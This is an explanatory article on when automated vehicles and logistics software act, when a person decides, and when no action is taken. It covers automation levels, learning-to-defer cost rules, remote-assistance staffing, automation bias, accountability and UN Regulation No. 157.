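# Human decision authority in AI-assisted vehicles and logistics: when the system acts, when a person acts, and when no action is taken

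## The acting step and its three outcomes

Human decision authority in transport and logistics is a person's power to decide whether an action goes ahead after software has assessed a situation. It is relevant wherever computers help drive vehicles, dispatch them or keep warehouses stocked. For example, a car's software may detect a slow vehicle ahead and calculate that changing lanes would save time, or a stock-control program may calculate that a depot will run out of bottled water by Thursday. In both cases, the assessment is complete, and the remaining step is to act on it or take no action.

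The acting step has three possible outcomes. If the software carries out the action without waiting for a person, the system executes. If a person carries it out using the software's information or recommendation, an AI-assisted human executes. If neither carries it out, the outcome is no action. These labels apply to any software, from a fixed reorder rule in a spreadsheet to a large neural network.

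### Four stages and ten levels

The usual way of locating the acting step comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. For example, as a delivery van closes on a stationary lorry, its cameras and radar detect the lorry (acquisition), and software estimates the distance and the time left before impact (analysis). The software then selects braking over steering around the lorry (selection), and the brakes come on (implementation).

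A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. One van might automate everything up to the choice to brake, then sound a tone so that the driver presses the pedal. Another could have the same sensors and analysis but brake by itself, so the two would differ at the acting step. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can add new coordination demands. For example, a driver who responds to a tone has a different job from one who judges the gap throughout, though both press the same pedal.

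Within each stage the model uses a scale that runs from fully manual to fully automatic. The best-known version is a list of ten levels that dates to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. Levels 5 and 6 matter most for the acting step. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a limited time. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on the vocabulary of human involvement in AI, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that the person's role changes in kind between these two levels, although the numbering makes the change look like a small increment.

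Levels 5 and 6 differ in the default, meaning what happens if the person gives no answer in time. Suppose the software proposes a different route for a lorry while the dispatcher is on the phone and doesn't respond. At level 5, the lorry keeps its old route. At level 6, with a veto window of one minute, the lorry switches to the new route when the minute is up.

### Four kinds of no action

A log that shows nothing happening can have four quite different explanations.

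The software may have found no need to act, for example because stock is above the reorder point or the object ahead looks like a road sign. It doesn't ask anyone about this assessment, so nobody has a chance to disagree, and the record is blank whether the assessment was right or wrong.

A person may refuse, meaning that they consider the action and decide against it. For example, the planner rejects the proposed order because a customer has just cancelled, or the driver declines a lane change because a motorcycle is coming up fast.

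A request may go unanswered because the planner is at lunch or the message is in a queue that nobody watches at night. If the system needs approval, it then takes no action, but under a veto rule it acts because nobody has objected.

A safeguard may also block the action. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives several examples of safeguards that block a person, including ignition locks that keep a car from starting after a failed breath test and controls that keep a jet engine's reverse thrust from engaging until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. Similar safeguards can restrain a computer. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe run-time assurance, in which a monitor that engineers fully understand checks the output of a more opaque controller,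 either a neural network or a human pilot, and changes that output when it would break a safety limit.

Changing an output goes further than blocking it, so it needs a different label. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It does not wait for the pilot, so this counts as a case where the system executes. Hobbs and Li report that it has been credited with saving 13 pilots since 2014. Its designers ranked avoiding interference with the pilot above preventing collisions, and set it to act only after a human pilot would already have manoeuvred.

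Distinguishing the four cases is useful because they need different repairs. Better sensors do not help if nobody reads the request, and more night-shift staff do not help if the software never sends one.

### Why stopping a vehicle is an action

Taking no action in a stock-control office simply leaves an order unsent, but a lorry travelling at 90 kilometres an hour covers another 25 metres every second that neither the system nor a person acts. Stopping the lorry requires one of them to brake, and usually also to steer and choose a place to stop.

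People often speak of stopping as the safe default, so it is easy to miss that stopping can require several actions. The technical term for this default is the minimal risk condition. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard also known as J3016, defines it as a stable, stopped condition to which a person or a system brings a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. By this definition, the condition reduces risk but does not guarantee safety. A vehicle may reach it by stopping in its current path, moving out of the traffic lanes first, or even returning to its depot. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless vehicle with a fault switches on its hazard lights, steers to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

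A vehicle that halts in a live lane also meets the definition, and the drivers behind then have to avoid it. So when software stops a vehicle because a person failed to answer, the record contains two events. The request ended in no action, and the system then executed a stop. Once the vehicle is stationary, staying put is no action, and it can stay there until somebody clears it to move.

### Who decides and who executes

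So far, the party that decides has mostly been the party that acts. Remote assistance is the clearest case in which one party decides and another acts. It concerns vehicles with an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task, usually within an operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed the system). When such a vehicle, with no driver on board, meets a situation that its system cannot manage, a distant person supplies information or advice so that the trip can continue. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that stops because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. The remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed, and the vehicle then drives itself over the bag.

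The case partly fits two of the outcomes because a person decided and the system executed. The software turned the wheels, which fits "system executes", but it waited for a person first, which the definition of that outcome rules out. It is better to record both facts, because assigning the case to only one outcome loses information.

Remote driving is simpler because a distant person both decides and executes, steering, braking or accelerating the vehicle in real time using what it transmits. SAE International does not count it as driving automation. The distinction between the two kinds of remote work entered the standard fairly late, with the definitions for remote support in the 2021 revision (*SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation*, 2021).

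A person can also carry out a choice that software made, as when a driver follows a navigation device's instruction to turn left. The driver could legally and physically have gone straight, so in one sense the decision is still the driver's, but a driver in an unfamiliar city at night may have little besides the device to rely on.

*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) classifies systems by who holds decision authority. In one of its logistics examples, software estimates stock levels and reorder points, and a person decides what to buy. The paper calls this "AI-in-the-loop" because the person is in charge and the software assists. In another, software forecasts shipping costs and a manager corrects its mistakes. The paper calls this "human-in-the-loop" because the software is in charge. Many other writers would use "human-in-the-loop" for the buying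 example, so readers can learn little from the phrase alone about who decides, and they need a test to find out.

### In the loop and on the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a controller observes, decides, acts and observes again. For Hobbs and Li, a person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop supervises a system that acts independently, and a person out of the loop has at most given some initial guidance. They consider approval suitable for discrete choices with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and supervision more suitable when people may decide too slowly.

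Baum and Laux replace the spatial image with a causal question: would the process still produce a result without the person? If not, the person is in the loop, as a necessary link. If it would, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop, as an outside corrector. They compare the necessary link to a gate and the corrector to a switch. A compulsory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become. A supervisor who watches attentively but doesn't intervene is still on the loop, because the same result would have occurred without the supervision.

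The occupant's role depends on the decision, so one person can have several roles in the same vehicle at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a car needs the occupant's confirmation before it changes lanes, so the occupant is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route around traffic unless the occupant overrides it, so the occupant is on the loop for routing. In an emergency, the car brakes by itself, too fast for anyone to correct, so the occupant cannot usefully supervise it at that moment. But if a person can adjust the sensitivity of the emergency braking beforehand, Baum and Laux count this as a further form of being on the loop, which they call anticipatory, in which the person shapes what the system may do before it acts.

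A stock reorder divides in much the same way. Suppose a depot's software calculates that it needs forty pallets of bottled water.

- If the software sends the order at once, the system executes. A planner who can cancel the order before it takes effect is on the loop. One who only reads a weekly summary is on the loop too, but can correct later orders and not this one.
- If the software prepares the order and waits until a planner has checked and released it, the planner is in the loop and an AI-assisted human executes. Releasing and sending are a single click, so the gap between deciding and executing that remote assistance opens up hardly exists here.
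- If the order is still on hold at the end of the day, the outcome is no action. The planner may have rejected it or never opened it, or a spending limit may have blocked it.

The test shows where a person sits in the causal chain, but not how well they do the job. Baum and Laux themselves note that someone who must click "approve" on every item, but does so without looking, is a necessary link and provides no real oversight. A well-prepared supervisor with the power to intervene may protect people better. Determining whether that is true in a given depot or vehicle requires evidence beyond the definitions.

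### Who must respond when driving automation reaches its limit

The most common vocabulary for automation in road vehicles is the six levels, from 0 to 5, in the SAE International standard. Most disputes involve Levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who or what must respond when the automation encounters something it cannot handle.

| Level | Who must respond at the limit | If a person gives no response |
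|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, who supervises throughout and may get no warning | The definition assigns no fallback to the system, though some vehicles brake to a stop |
| 3 | A person ready to take over, after a takeover request or an obvious fault | The vehicle may have a separate function that stops it in its path |
| 4 | The automated driving system | The system reaches a minimal risk condition by itself |

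A takeover request, which the standard calls a "request to intervene", is an alert that the person should resume driving promptly or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. The person does not have to watch the road but must be able to notice the alert. At Level 4 the person may be asleep. The vehicle may still prompt someone to take the wheel when the motorway ends, but its safety does not depend on a response.

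Some Level 3 systems can pull onto a clear shoulder unaided. They are still Level 3 if they cannot do so whenever it is needed, because a person must remain available for the cases they cannot handle.

These levels describe how the manufacturer intends a feature to work, so they can't be determined by watching what happens on the road. Under the standard, someone who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat with a Level 3 system engaged is still the person who must respond. The levels apply to individual features rather than whole vehicles, since one car can have several features at different levels. They exclude automatic emergency braking because it intervenes only for a moment, even though it is a clear case of the system executing at the acting step. The standard describes technical roles and does not define the legal duties that go with them.

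### Objections to a single scale

Shneiderman argues that any single scale from human control to computer control misleads designers because it implies that more automation must mean less human control. He prefers two separate axes, so that a device can rate high on both, and he criticises the SAE levels for adopting a trade-off he thinks unnecessary. He also quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected.

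The criticism applies more to how people read the scales than to the scales themselves. SAE International states that its level numbers imply no ranking, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, and the 2000 model already lets the level of automation vary across four stages. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens, who helped develop that model, defends it, arguing that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can address some of the doubts about its use in design.

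A level number leaves out how people and machines depend on each other. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who could have reached the same judgement without the system from one whose judgement takes its content from the system's picture of the world. An operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots through camera feeds and steps in based on an independent view of the work is the first kind. A planner who has learned everything about local demand from the software's forecasts is closer to the second. Both can cancel what the software proposes, and they could have the same number on a ten-level scale.

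## Theory: when a decision should go to a person

A planner's power to cancel an order is useful only if the software shows the planner the right orders. The same is true of drivers and remote assistants, so a designer has to choose which cases go to a person. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, wrote that engineers had known about the problem of dividing roles between people and computers for more than 60 years but had made little progress on it.

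Part of the problem has an exact answer if someone can put numbers on it. Each of the three outcomes at the acting step has an expected loss, which is the sum of the losses that could follow from it, each multiplied by its probability. The designer picks the outcome with the lowest expected loss. Finding the numbers is the hard part, and several of the arguments about human decision points are disagreements about them.

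### From the reject option to an expected-cost rule

The idea began with machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can guess at a smudged digit or reject it and leave it for someone else to read. Chow (1957) treated this choice as a problem in statistical decision theory, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rejection rule and showed how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other.

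With two possible labels, let the penalty for an error be 1 and the penalty for a rejection be c. The machine should choose a label if that label's probability is above 1 − c, and reject otherwise. If c is 0.2, the probability must be above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine can follow this rule without knowing the exact probability, since it would choose the label at either 88% or 96%.

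Chow's c stands for everything that happens after a rejection, so the rule doesn't account for how well the next reader does. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compared the person and the machine directly. Their method requires the rates at which each misses real failures and raises false alarms, the prior probability of a failure, the costs of wrong decisions, and the benefits of right ones.

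An invented example shows how the choice between machine and person can change even when their error rates stay the same. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 situations, and missing it causes a loss of 10,000. The machine misses 1% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 2% of safe situations. The person misses 10% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe situations. If a false alarm causes a loss of 10, the average loss per situation is about 0.30 with the machine and 1.01 with the person, so the machine should have the task. If a false alarm means hard braking in front of other traffic and causes a loss of 100, the averages become about 2.10 and 1.10, so the person should have it.

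This comparison assigns a whole task to one party. Later work on "learning to defer" compares the two parties case by case. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), a model either predicts or passes the case to a decision-maker, and a gate estimates which of the two would do better on that case. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) jointly train a classifier and a rejector that sends each case to either the classifier or the expert. Under the ideal rule, the rejector defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right on that case as the classifier's best answer.

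A system may keep a case it is unsure about because the person would do even worse. It may also hand over a case it is fairly confident about because, as Mozannar and Sontag note, the expert may have information the model lacks. For example, a dispatcher may have just heard by phone that a customer's loading bay is shut.

These pieces give three losses to compare for a vehicle or a depot. Let p_s be the chance that the system errs if it acts alone, and p_h the chance that the outcome is wrong after a person decides. C is the harm from an error, D the loss from the delay while the person answers, and S the loss from stopping.

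- Acting alone costs p_s × C.
- Asking costs D + p_h × C.
- Stopping costs S.

### A worked example

Suppose a driverless van is stopped behind a parked lorry on a quiet street. It could cross the centre line to pass, ask a remote assistant whether to pass, or stay where it is. In this example, C = 10,000, S = 60 and p_h = 0.002. The delay cost D is 5 when an assistant is free and 50 when there is a backlog. All these figures are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

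| Chance that the system errs (p_s) | Delay cost (D) | Act alone | Ask | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 60 | Act alone |
| 0.01 | 5 | 100 | 25 | 60 | Ask |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 | 70 | 60 | Stop |
| 0.004 | 5 | 40 | 25 | 60 | Ask |
| 0.004 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 60 | Act alone |

A different outcome is best in each of the first three rows. The van acts on an easy case, refers a harder one to a person, and stops if the person would take too long to answer.

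The last two rows are less comfortable, because they show that a backlog can make the van act without asking. The van should act alone when p_s is below 0.0025 if there is no backlog, but a backlog raises that limit to 0.006 and means that asking is never the cheapest choice. At p_s = 0.004, the van therefore asks when the control room is quiet and acts alone when the control room is busy. The rule is working correctly, because waiting does cost more during a backlog, but a company that programs it should expect more unsupervised action when its staff are overloaded.

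The answer also depends on whose costs the company counts. If D covers only staff time and late parcels, it leaves out the cost to drivers stuck behind the van. S can leave out the same cost, and it varies far more than D from place to place. A stop that costs 60 on a quiet street could cost 500 in a motorway lane, and then the van in the third row should ask despite the backlog.

### What the system has to know

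The rule's main assumption is that the system can estimate p_s accurately. As with Chow's rule, the estimate only has to place p_s on the correct side of a threshold, but the threshold in the example is 0.0025, so the system has to distinguish a risk of 2 in 1,000 from a risk of 3 in 1,000. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 0.0025, a tester needs about 1,200 comparable cases without an error. There may never be that many cases of the unusual situations in which the question of handing the decision to a person arises.

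*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. In the van example, overconfidence costs more than excessive caution. If the true p_s is 0.01 but the system estimates 0.001, the van acts at an expected cost of 100 when it could have asked a person at a cost of 25. If the true p_s is 0.001 but the system estimates 0.01, the van asks at a cost of 25 when it could have acted at an expected cost of 10.

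A system that learns while in use may also remain overconfident because it stops collecting the evidence that would correct it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that either answers a question or sends it to a queue of experts. The system learns whether the model was right only when an expert reviews the case. If early results overstate the model's accuracy on one type of case, the system stops referring those cases and so never corrects the estimate. The paper's remedy is to use a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in, so that the system refers more cases at first.

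The model assumes that experts are always right (p_h = 0), and it was tested on mathematical and medical questions. A vehicle also gets some feedback when it acts alone, because a collision is hard to miss. But a gap that was half a metre too small may leave no evidence, so the problem of missing evidence still partly applies to vehicles.

The other error rate, p_h, is no more stable. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A tired assistant in the van example might have a p_h of 0.006, which would raise the cost of asking from 25 to 65 and make stopping the cheaper option.

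Mou and colleagues built a system that adjusts to this drift by tracking the expert's recent results. In an image-sorting task, it raised combined accuracy from 90.38% to 93.70% for the simulated annotator whose performance fell most sharply. Replaying that annotator's real answers gave a similar gain. They did not test drivers or dispatchers. The system takes over more cases when it rates the person as less reliable, and they acknowledge the risk that this removes human checks when the system is also wrong.

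### When many vehicles ask at once

So far D has been a given number. In practice it depends on how many other requests are being made, so a human decision point can fail even if every person involved is competent.

As an illustration, suppose that in a very bad hour a company has 800 cars that each need help after every 3 minutes of driving, and 70 agents who each need 30 seconds per request. The agents can answer 140 requests a minute, but if all 800 cars were moving, they would send about 267. The queue therefore grows until only 420 cars are moving, because 420 cars send 140 requests a minute (420 ÷ 3). Of the 380 stationary cars, 70 are getting help and 310 are waiting, for an average of a little over two minutes.

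In this situation, adding cars lengthens the queue without increasing the number driving. If requests arrived evenly, the 70 agents could support 490 cars without a queue, with 420 driving and 70 getting help. Serving all 800 without waiting would take at least 115 agents. If the stationary cars block others, so that each car needs help after 2 minutes instead of 3, only 280 can be driving at once.

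Ordinary demand is much lower. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. The estimate assumes that each vehicle needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours, the rate at which the automated vehicles of Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, disengaged in California in 2018. At that rate, the 800 cars would send about two requests an hour. The figure is old, and a disengagement during testing is not quite the same as a request for help, but one agent could probably still handle the demand.

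Ordinary requests arrive separately, but a power cut or a flood causes many at once, as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 did. The 2024 paper gives the example of a lockdown in which all the affected vehicles need a remote driver at the same time. That produces 147,000 requests, or nearly eight for each of Goodall's operators, even if every shift worked at once.

Common staffing formulas can hide this risk. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses a standard queueing model to find the smallest team that keeps the chance of everyone being busy below a chosen limit. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 14 supervisors if an average of 5 vehicles need one at any moment, and 71 if an average of 50 do. Larger fleets therefore seem to need proportionally fewer spare supervisors, but this depends on vehicles needing help independently of one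 another.

*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) drops that assumption and calculates how many remote operators an urban fleet of driverless taxis needs when requests arrive in batches. Even with the largest batches it considers, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles needs at most 1,000 operators. This is only modestly reassuring, because an ordinary taxi company also has one driver per vehicle.

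The number of staff needed also depends on the type of help. Remote driving occupies a person for the whole drive, so it needs far more staff than answering questions does. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), one remote driver for every two trucks kept the average wait below 20 minutes. That wait may be tolerable for a truck parked at a depot, but not for one stopped in traffic.

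If D rises with the queue, the threshold for asking should move with it. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) examine social-media platforms that send a post for human review when its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed limits. Reviewers fall behind when many borderline posts arrive together, and when few arrive they have time to spare while the software makes mistakes they could have caught. Lykouris and Weng instead send a post for review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the software is greater than the estimated delay it would cause for other posts.

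Saketos and colleagues reach a similar rule for cases waiting for experts. In their model, when one expert finishes at most one case per round, the expected waiting cost of clearing a queue of length b is proportional to b(b + 1), so the waiting cost for a queue of 20 is nearly four times that for a queue of 10.

A congestion-aware rule would stop the 800 cars from adding requests that nobody can answer soon, but without answers, each car would still have to either act on a doubtful assessment or stay where it is. To avoid that choice, the company needs spare agents, a way to apply one answer to every car at the same dark traffic light, or cars that need to ask less often.

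### Why a second check needs independence

Asking a person also has to produce a better decision than the system would make alone, and this depends on whether the person makes the same mistakes as the system. Suppose the system makes 10,000 proposals with p_s = 0.01, so that 100 are wrong. If the person accepts 2% of the wrong proposals, 2 get through, a rate of 0.0002. If the person accepts 30%, 30 get through, a rate of 0.003, which is fifteen times as high.

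The van example used a p_h of 0.002. At p_s = 0.01, this describes a person who accepts a fifth of the wrong proposals and never overrides a correct one. Using the same p_h for harder cases would be a mistake. If the system errs one time in ten and the person still accepts a fifth of its errors, p_h becomes 0.02 and the cost of asking rises from 25 to 205. A designer therefore has to measure the person's errors on the cases the system refers, especially those where the system is wrong.

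A person and the software can make the same error for several reasons. The person may be looking at the same glare-filled camera image that caused the software's error. A planner may know local demand only through the software's forecasts, the dependence that Baum and Laux describe. Or the person may have got used to agreeing with the software, a tendency called automation bias that experimenters have measured.

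*Systems with Human Monitors* treats an automated alarm and its human monitor as two noisy channels with partly correlated errors. The analysis shows that the pair does not perform best when designers set the alarm's threshold to suit the alarm alone, as they usually do, because the person's way of monitoring interacts with the threshold. For example, a more sensitive alarm catches more hazards by itself but also changes how seriously the person takes it.

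This effect is strong when hazards are rare. Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm goes off in 99% of the dangerous situations and 1% of the safe ones. About 10 in 11 alerts are then false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes how operators may come to ignore a system with many false alarms. It also cites earlier work in which the person and the automation together outperformed the person alone only when false alarms were fairly rare. Asking a person "to be on the safe side" can therefore raise p_h for the requests that matter.

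Even a weak check may be worth having. At a delay cost of 5, the person who accepts 30% of wrong proposals lowers the total cost from 100 to 35. But a company can't multiply two error rates that it measured separately and present the result as the safety of the combination.

### Unfamiliar situations and the ironies of automation

A common safety reason for giving a decision to a person is that an automated system is designed for a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain. The software's estimate of its own error rate is based on conditions its engineers knew about, so the estimate is least reliable in conditions they did not foresee. A person can apply general knowledge in those conditions. For example, someone who has never seen a carnival float on a ring road can still work out that it is moving slowly and that people may be walking beside it.

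Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic objection in *Ironies of Automation*. In industrial process control, she wrote, designers automated what they could and left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator had little to do for long periods, then had to handle the hardest problems in the plant with less practice than before and little sense of what had led up to them. She argued that automation could in this way expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them. The occupant of a car that drives itself until it meets something strange is in the same position.

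The objection seems right about the structure of the job, but parts of it rest on less evidence than its fame suggests. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) lists deskilling, the loss of manual skill through disuse, among six pitfalls of automation and reports that experimental evidence for it is scarce. It describes a 1958 laboratory study in which people learned to keep a model aircraft level and returned to the task one or two years later. They performed worse in their first 15 minutes back than at the end of training. Most of the skill had probably survived, but a driver who must suddenly take over does not have 15 minutes to warm up. The paper also cites studies in which automation improved drivers' awareness of the road, apparently because motivated drivers had attention to spare.

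One response is to keep the person in the task throughout. In haptic shared control, the driver and the system steer at the same time, and the driver feels the system's intentions as forces on the wheel. Of the three authors, one considers this a remedy for the pitfalls, while another argues that having the driver and the system take turns is the more promising way to improve road safety. All three agree that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and taking turns works better in simple ones.

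Remote assistance may also reduce the problem of lack of practice, because an assistant who answers questions from a whole fleet deals with exceptions all day, unlike a car's occupant. The assistant still starts each case without knowing what led up to it. Having time to look around removes some of this difficulty, but the assistant has that time only if the vehicle can stop safely.

### Legal and moral discretion

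Some choices require moral judgment as well as prediction. A driver may cross a solid line to get past a broken-down bus, or mount a kerb to make room for an ambulance. A dispatcher with one lorry left may have to choose between a hospital and a supermarket that paid for priority. Software can rank these options once someone has set the values of C, D and S, but setting them is a moral choice, and the risk often falls on people other than those who save time. This is a reason to leave such decisions to a person who can depart from a rule for good cause and explain why.

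A person can approve a decision without exercising such judgement. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a United States delegation to talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The delegation added that people can also exercise judgement through the use of automation. Freight is a very different setting, but the same criticism could apply to an agent who has 30 seconds per request.

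Ben Green takes the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. Worse, he argues, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

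Green writes about government decisions about people, which differ from decisions on a road in speed and physical risk, but his demand for evidence carries over easily. It is compatible with human discretion because people can exercise discretion in advance. In Baum and Laux's anticipatory role, a company's staff can decide, with time to consult others, when vehicles may cross a solid line or which customers come first in a shortage. Only the cases that this policy does not cover would then need a live decision. There would be far fewer of these, so each could get more than 30 seconds.

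### Irreversible harm and short deadlines

Perhaps the most intuitive reason to require a person's consent is that a decision could cause irreversible harm, such as a pedestrian's death, rather than a mistake like a wrong stock order, which can be returned to the supplier. The United States weapons directive that Firlej and Taeihagh analyse reflects this concern. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended should either seek further input from an operator or terminate the engagement.

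The expected-cost rule supports that second option more strongly than the first. If C in the van example rises to 1,000,000 while p_s stays at 0.001 and D at 5, the expected cost is 1,000 for acting alone, 2,005 for asking and still 60 for stopping. When the harm is very large, the delay hardly matters, and the choice between acting and asking depends on whether the system or the person errs less often. Stopping is better than both as long as it is harmless. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to take no action when in doubt, and it supports asking a person only if that person is more reliable or if stopping for good is unacceptable.

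The risk of irreversible harm can even be an argument for machine authority, because in traffic the delay in waiting for a person may cause that harm. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyse a car whose computer monitors both the traffic and the driver. If the vehicle in front brakes hard and the driver does nothing, the computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. A warning prevents the crash only if three things happen: the computer detects the danger, it detects that the driver is not braking, and the driver responds in time. Automatic braking needs only the first two. With invented probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.6 for these steps, the warning would prevent 56% of these crashes and automatic braking would prevent 94%.

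Their argument accounts for computer error. In a safe situation, a needless warning is as likely as needless braking, but the warning annoys the driver and reduces trust, whereas the braking may cause a rear-end collision. Waiting until the last moment lets the computer assess the danger more accurately, which helps automatic braking but leaves the driver less time to react to a warning. The designers of the F-16's ground-collision system chose late intervention.

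Inagaki and Sheridan apply the same method to a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. Blocking the steering prevents the most crashes, but if the computer is wrong, the driver loses a safe opportunity to move over. They also consider making the wheel stiffer, so that the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept a blocked lane change, even though the experimenters assumed the computer never erred. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine doing what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want.

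This is a strong case for letting the system act within a narrow class of actions, where the deadline is shorter than a person's response time and the right action is nearly always the same. It does not apply to the parked lorry, where the van can wait. For many choices in transport, the system can extend a short deadline by stopping the vehicle and then asking a person. The person decides the next move, but the vehicle stands still in the meantime and the queue gains another request.

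### Accountability

A human decision point can also make someone answerable. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible when an autonomous system directly causes a harm that nobody foresaw. It may be hard to connect the engineers with the particular event, and the machine is not an obvious candidate for blame. If a named person approved the action, that person seems to be responsible.

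Madeleine Clare Elish argues that this answer is often unfair. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which is built to crush in a collision to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the technology and the company behind it, because the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had very little control over what happened.

The earlier figures show how this could happen to a careful worker. An agent who answers a request every 30 seconds handles 960 in an eight-hour shift. If 1% of the system's proposals are wrong and the agent misses only 2% of those, the agent will approve a harmful proposal about once every five shifts. If the agent misses 30% of them, that rises to about three times a shift. Each of these approvals looks like a personal lapse afterwards, but the company could have calculated the rate beforehand from the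 number of agents and the time it allowed them.

Elish objects to holding people accountable for what they did not control, so one reply is to match accountability to control. An agent can fairly answer for a decision if they could see the scene, had time to think, and could refuse without penalty. Whoever chose the staffing level, the time limit and the default when no answer comes is responsible for those choices. Records of individual decisions would help investigators tell these responsibilities apart, but Mou and colleagues warn that a company could also use such records to monitor its workers, and they recommend restricting the data to the deferral decision. That restriction would make it harder to blame an agent unfairly, but also harder to find out after a crash whether the agent had a real chance to refuse.

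## Laws and standards: who is assigned which role

Whether a person had a fair chance to refuse depends partly on the role the law gave them. That role covers who may start an action, who must answer a request, how long that person has to answer, and what happens if they don't. Under most road-vehicle laws, the vehicle stops if no one answers. The laws differ much more on the time allowed. UN Regulation No. 157 specifies it in seconds, whereas Germany's law on driverless vehicles sets no number.

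### UN Regulation No. 157, step by step

UN Regulation No. 157 covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which drive a vehicle along a motorway while the driver does something else. These are Level 3 features under SAE International's levels of driving automation. The regulation is a type-approval rule, meaning that an authority checks a vehicle design against it before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020).

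The original speed limit was 60 km/h. The United Nations' amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) raises it to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes by themselves during an emergency stop. In July 2026, OICA and CLEPA, the associations of car makers and parts suppliers, proposed a further change in *UN R157* (2026), under which an authority would consult its foreign counterparts at least 30 days before approving a system for use in several countries.

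The system is off each time the engine starts, and only a deliberate action by the driver activates it. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. Once active, the system needs no confirmation for individual actions. In a car or van with suitable sensors, for example, it may overtake a slower vehicle, but under the 2023 text it may not start an ordinary lane change in a lorry or bus. In Baum and Laux's terms, the driver is "in the loop" when activating the system and "on the loop" for what it does next.

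The system must keep checking that the driver is available to take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or an input to the controls, have confirmed availability in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is deemed unavailable, the system warns them at once. If the warning has no effect for 15 seconds, the system must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". It also issues a request if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than one second.

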